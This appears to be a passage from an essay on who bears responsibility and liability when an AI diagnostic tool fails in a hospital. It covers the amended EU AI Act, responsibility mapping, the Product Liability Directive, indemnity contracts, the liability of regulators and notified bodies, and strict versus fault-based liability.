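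In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to make this easier. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must cooperate with the new one. Where relevant, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Further up the supply chain, the supplier and the model's developer must agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier needs to comply. Regulators will be able to fine large companies that break either rule up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

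The original provider owes no such cooperation if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Suppose a hospital sets up a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency, although the chatbot's terms forbid this. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the new rule does not oblige the chatbot's developer to warn the hospital about known failures. The exception is reasonable for a developer that really tries to prevent medical use, but a developer could also simply add the prohibition to its terms and go on earning money from hospitals that ignore it.

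### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Documentation from developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
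| High-risk products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The hospital's tool falls in the medical device category, so Articles 14, 25 and 26 will not apply to it until August 2028. If the supplier puts it on the market before then and never significantly changes its design, the articles may never apply, unless the tool is intended for public authorities.

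EU medical device law already requires suppliers to manage risks and monitor their tools after sale. It places far fewer duties on hospitals, so the delay matters most for the rules on competent oversight and monitoring. Employers must already support their staff's AI literacy, but the amendment relaxed this duty so that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that the more specific training requirement in Article 26 remains.

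Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" because its main effect is delay. Raposo undervalues the new rules on disclosing failure modes, which could have alerted a hospital to the problem with portable X-rays. But those rules are also on hold, so for now a hospital has to negotiate for the same information.

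### Mapping who is responsible for what

A law can assign a duty without showing whether the recipient can fulfil it. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues developed a way to check this by mapping responsibilities in the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor is a person, an organisation or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Each entry on the map also specifies whether the responsibility is role, causal, moral or legal. An AI system can have only role and causal responsibility.

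The method works roughly as follows.

1. List everyone who runs or uses the system, along with their tasks and the information they rely on.
2. Work back to the people and organisations that developed the system or supplied its data.
3. Draw the links between them, including who has power over whom.
4. Examine each task with a set of prompts. Is it missing, insufficient, incorrect, duplicated, or done too early or too late? Does the wrong actor have it, or does that actor have too much to do?
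5. Trace how each problem could affect safety, then add tasks or move them.

The researchers applied this to a program they were developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a related condition within six months. The published extract of their analysis lists seven problems, and the remedies for four of them rely on the clinician's expertise. One remedy for wrong predictions is to show the clinician which facts about the patient influenced the prediction. But the researchers also warn that this information may add little, and their remedy for that is again the clinician's expertise. They conclude that the program may increase the clinician's burden of risk and make the clinician a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a system's mistakes.

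Applied to the hospital with the portable machine, the method could produce a map like this.

| Task | Who has it | Problem | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on portable X-rays | Nobody | Missing | The supplier, using images from hospitals |
| Explain which machines the tool suits | Supplier | Insufficient, because it gives only average accuracy | The supplier |
| Look for tumours the tool has missed | Radiologist | Overloaded | The hospital, which sets the workload |
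| Notice that the tool misses too many tumours | Hospital | Wrong actor | The supplier or a regulator |

The hospital has a duty to monitor the tool but cannot detect this fault reliably. Suppose five of its patients each year have a tumour on a portable X-ray. If the tool missed one tumour in ten on these X-rays, as it does on ordinary ones, then in 92 per cent of years it would miss no more than one of the five. It actually misses three in ten, but in 53 per cent of years it would still miss no more than one, so the hospital would see nothing unusual in most years even if it followed up every patient. Forty such hospitals would together have 200 of these patients a year, and the tool would miss about 60 tumours instead of about 20. The supplier should therefore be responsible for finding the pattern, and each hospital for sending the supplier its patients' later diagnoses.

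The evidence for the method is limited. Ryan, Porter and colleagues mapped only their own program and the Uber crash in Tempe, whose causes they already knew. They accept that judgements about moral accountability may be highly subjective, and they have not tested whether a map drawn before an accident would identify its causes.

A map can also become evidence in court. The researchers think this protects engineers who can show they worked carefully. But a hospital that has recorded that a radiologist is overloaded and done nothing cannot easily claim it did not know. Hospitals therefore have a reason either to reduce the workload or to avoid drawing the map.

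### How the patient could get compensation

From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) to products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even when the manufacturer was not negligent. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

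The patient still has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused harm, but the directive makes both easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for portable machines. The court presumes a defect if the supplier refuses, if the tool breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

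Because of the delay to the AI Act, the patient cannot rely on a breach of its high-risk rules for medical devices until August 2028, but could rely on a breach of existing medical device law instead.

To decide whether a tool is defective, the court asks whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how its makers could reasonably foresee hospitals using it. Mistakes alone do not make it defective. The patient has a good case against the supplier if it published one accuracy figure and never mentioned portable machines. If the supplier clearly ruled out portable machines and the hospital used the tool with them anyway, the patient may do better to sue the hospital. In either case, the hardest part may be showing that an earlier diagnosis would have led to a better outcome.

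The developer of the general-purpose model is also liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and the hospital's mistakes do not reduce what the companies owe the patient. But a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defence. Where it applies, a victim may still bear the loss from a failure nobody could have expected, which is the hardest part of Matthias's responsibility gap to close.

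The directive does not cover a hospital that merely uses the tool badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what the AI did. According to a legal analysis cited in *What's my role?*, the proposal did not address the technical difficulty of tracing what caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A patient who thinks the hospital overloaded its radiologist must therefore rely on national negligence law.

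### Contracts that push the loss down the chain

Companies often agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. The Product Liability Directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but generally leaves companies free to divide the cost among themselves. Nguyen and colleagues consider this division more a matter for contract law, because developers and deployers are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. This argument is convincing for two large technology companies, but less so for a small hospital that has to accept a supplier's standard terms.

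Suppose the contract requires the hospital to indemnify (reimburse) the supplier for any claim over a result that a radiologist approved. If the patient wins €200,000 from the supplier, the supplier recovers the money from the hospital. Since a radiologist approves every result, the hospital has in effect insured the supplier against the tool's mistakes.

A limit on the supplier's liability has a similar effect. If the contract caps it at one year's fees, or €50,000, and the patient wins €200,000 from the hospital, the hospital bears at least €150,000, even if the supplier was mostly at fault.

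The AI Act will require the supplier and the model's developer to agree in writing on information and access, but not on who pays. Hospitals should try to negotiate both kinds of terms. A hospital could ask for accuracy figures for each type of X-ray machine and advance notice of changes to the model. It could also limit the indemnity it gives to its own mistakes, such as using the tool on children when the instructions forbid it.

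### What regulators answer for

A hospital that buys an approved tool relies partly on whoever approved it. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies, many of them private companies, assess medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, notified bodies for medical devices may also check devices against the AI Act's requirements if they have already shown that they are independent and competent. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A single assessment saves time, but it requires assessors who understand machine learning as well as medicine.

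According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), once the EU publishes standards for the Act, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with it. Whoever writes the standards will therefore help decide how much testing is enough.

Different regulators oversee different parts of the hospital's tool. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment strengthened the AI Office's powers to inspect companies and compel them to provide information about certain AI systems. Those powers do not cover AI in medical devices, even if the same company developed both the model and the device. If a new version of the model makes the tool less accurate, the two regulators will have to share what they know to find the cause.

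Regulators may soon get less information about medical devices. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to reduce notified bodies' surveillance audits to one every two years and to give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Some software would also move to a lower risk class. If a reclassified tool no longer needed an outside assessment, it would stop being high-risk under the AI Act's rule for products, and a hospital using it would no longer have duties under Article 26.

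The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing, so it has an interest in strict rules. But the proposal still deserves careful examination because of its effect on hospitals.

When an approved system fails, the regulator rarely pays damages. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the claimants argued that the FAA had negligently certified an aircraft that later caught fire. The US Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue, because the FAA's decision to rely on the manufacturer and only spot-check its work was a policy choice that the law protects from such suits. Checks delegated to the manufacturer in this way later failed with the Boeing 737 MAX.

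Notified bodies have less protection from liability than regulators. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and women who had received them sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified the company's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, but must act on evidence that a device may not comply. National law determines whether patients can claim compensation, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

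Regulatory approval does not settle who is liable when a system fails. Aldhafeeri found that liability remains unresolved when radiologists rely on a tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and the tool misses an abnormality. A regulator that had to pay for every such failure might approve very little. Legislators could still require it to publish what it tested, what it left to the manufacturer and how it responded to later reports, so that hospitals would know how far to rely on its approval.

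### Strict liability or shared fault

In 2013, Giuseppe Contissa, Giovanni Sartor and colleagues argued that automation would move liability for air traffic accidents from controllers towards their employers and the companies that supply the technology. A controller who makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to be negligent, and more accidents result from how others designed or organised the work. They also developed the Legal Case, a procedure for examining who might be liable, for use while designers can still change the system. But liability does not move automatically, as Elish and Hwang's history of autopilots shows.

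Legislators can shift responsibility to developers by making them strictly liable. The main argument for this is that the developer is often the only party that can correct a fault everywhere. In the example of forty hospitals, the tool misses about 40 extra tumours a year in total. If each led to a successful claim for €200,000, the claims would total €8 million a year. A supplier that had to pay this would readily spend €1 million on retraining the tool. If indemnities passed the cost to the hospitals, each would lose about €200,000 a year, too little to justify paying for the retraining alone, even if the supplier allowed it.

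Strict liability has drawbacks. If the supplier paid for every missed tumour, hospitals would have less financial reason to give radiologists enough time. Small suppliers might be unable to get insurance, and patients could lose access to tools that find more tumours than they miss. The Product Liability Directive avoids some of these problems by requiring that the product be defective, but patients then have to argue about what counts as a defect.

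Fault-based sharing makes each organisation pay for its own mistakes. Colorado adopted such a rule in 2026 for discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law would not cover a missed tumour, but the same principle could be applied to one. If each organisation had to pay only its own share and the supplier went bankrupt, the patient would lose the supplier's share. The patient would also have to show what each organisation did wrong, mostly from records that only those organisations hold.

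The two approaches can work together. The patient could claim the full amount from the supplier or the hospital without proving fault, and the two organisations could then divide the cost according to fault. They have the records, lawyers and engineers to argue about who was at fault. The directive already works much like this among manufacturers, but it leaves out the hospital.

Indemnities could undermine this arrangement, because a powerful supplier could use one to make the hospital pay for harm regardless of who was at fault. Legislators could prevent this by making an indemnity unenforceable when it covers a fault that the paying party had no means to find or correct. The hospital would still have to pay for harm caused by overloading its radiologist, but not for harm caused by weaknesses in the tool that the supplier never disclosed.
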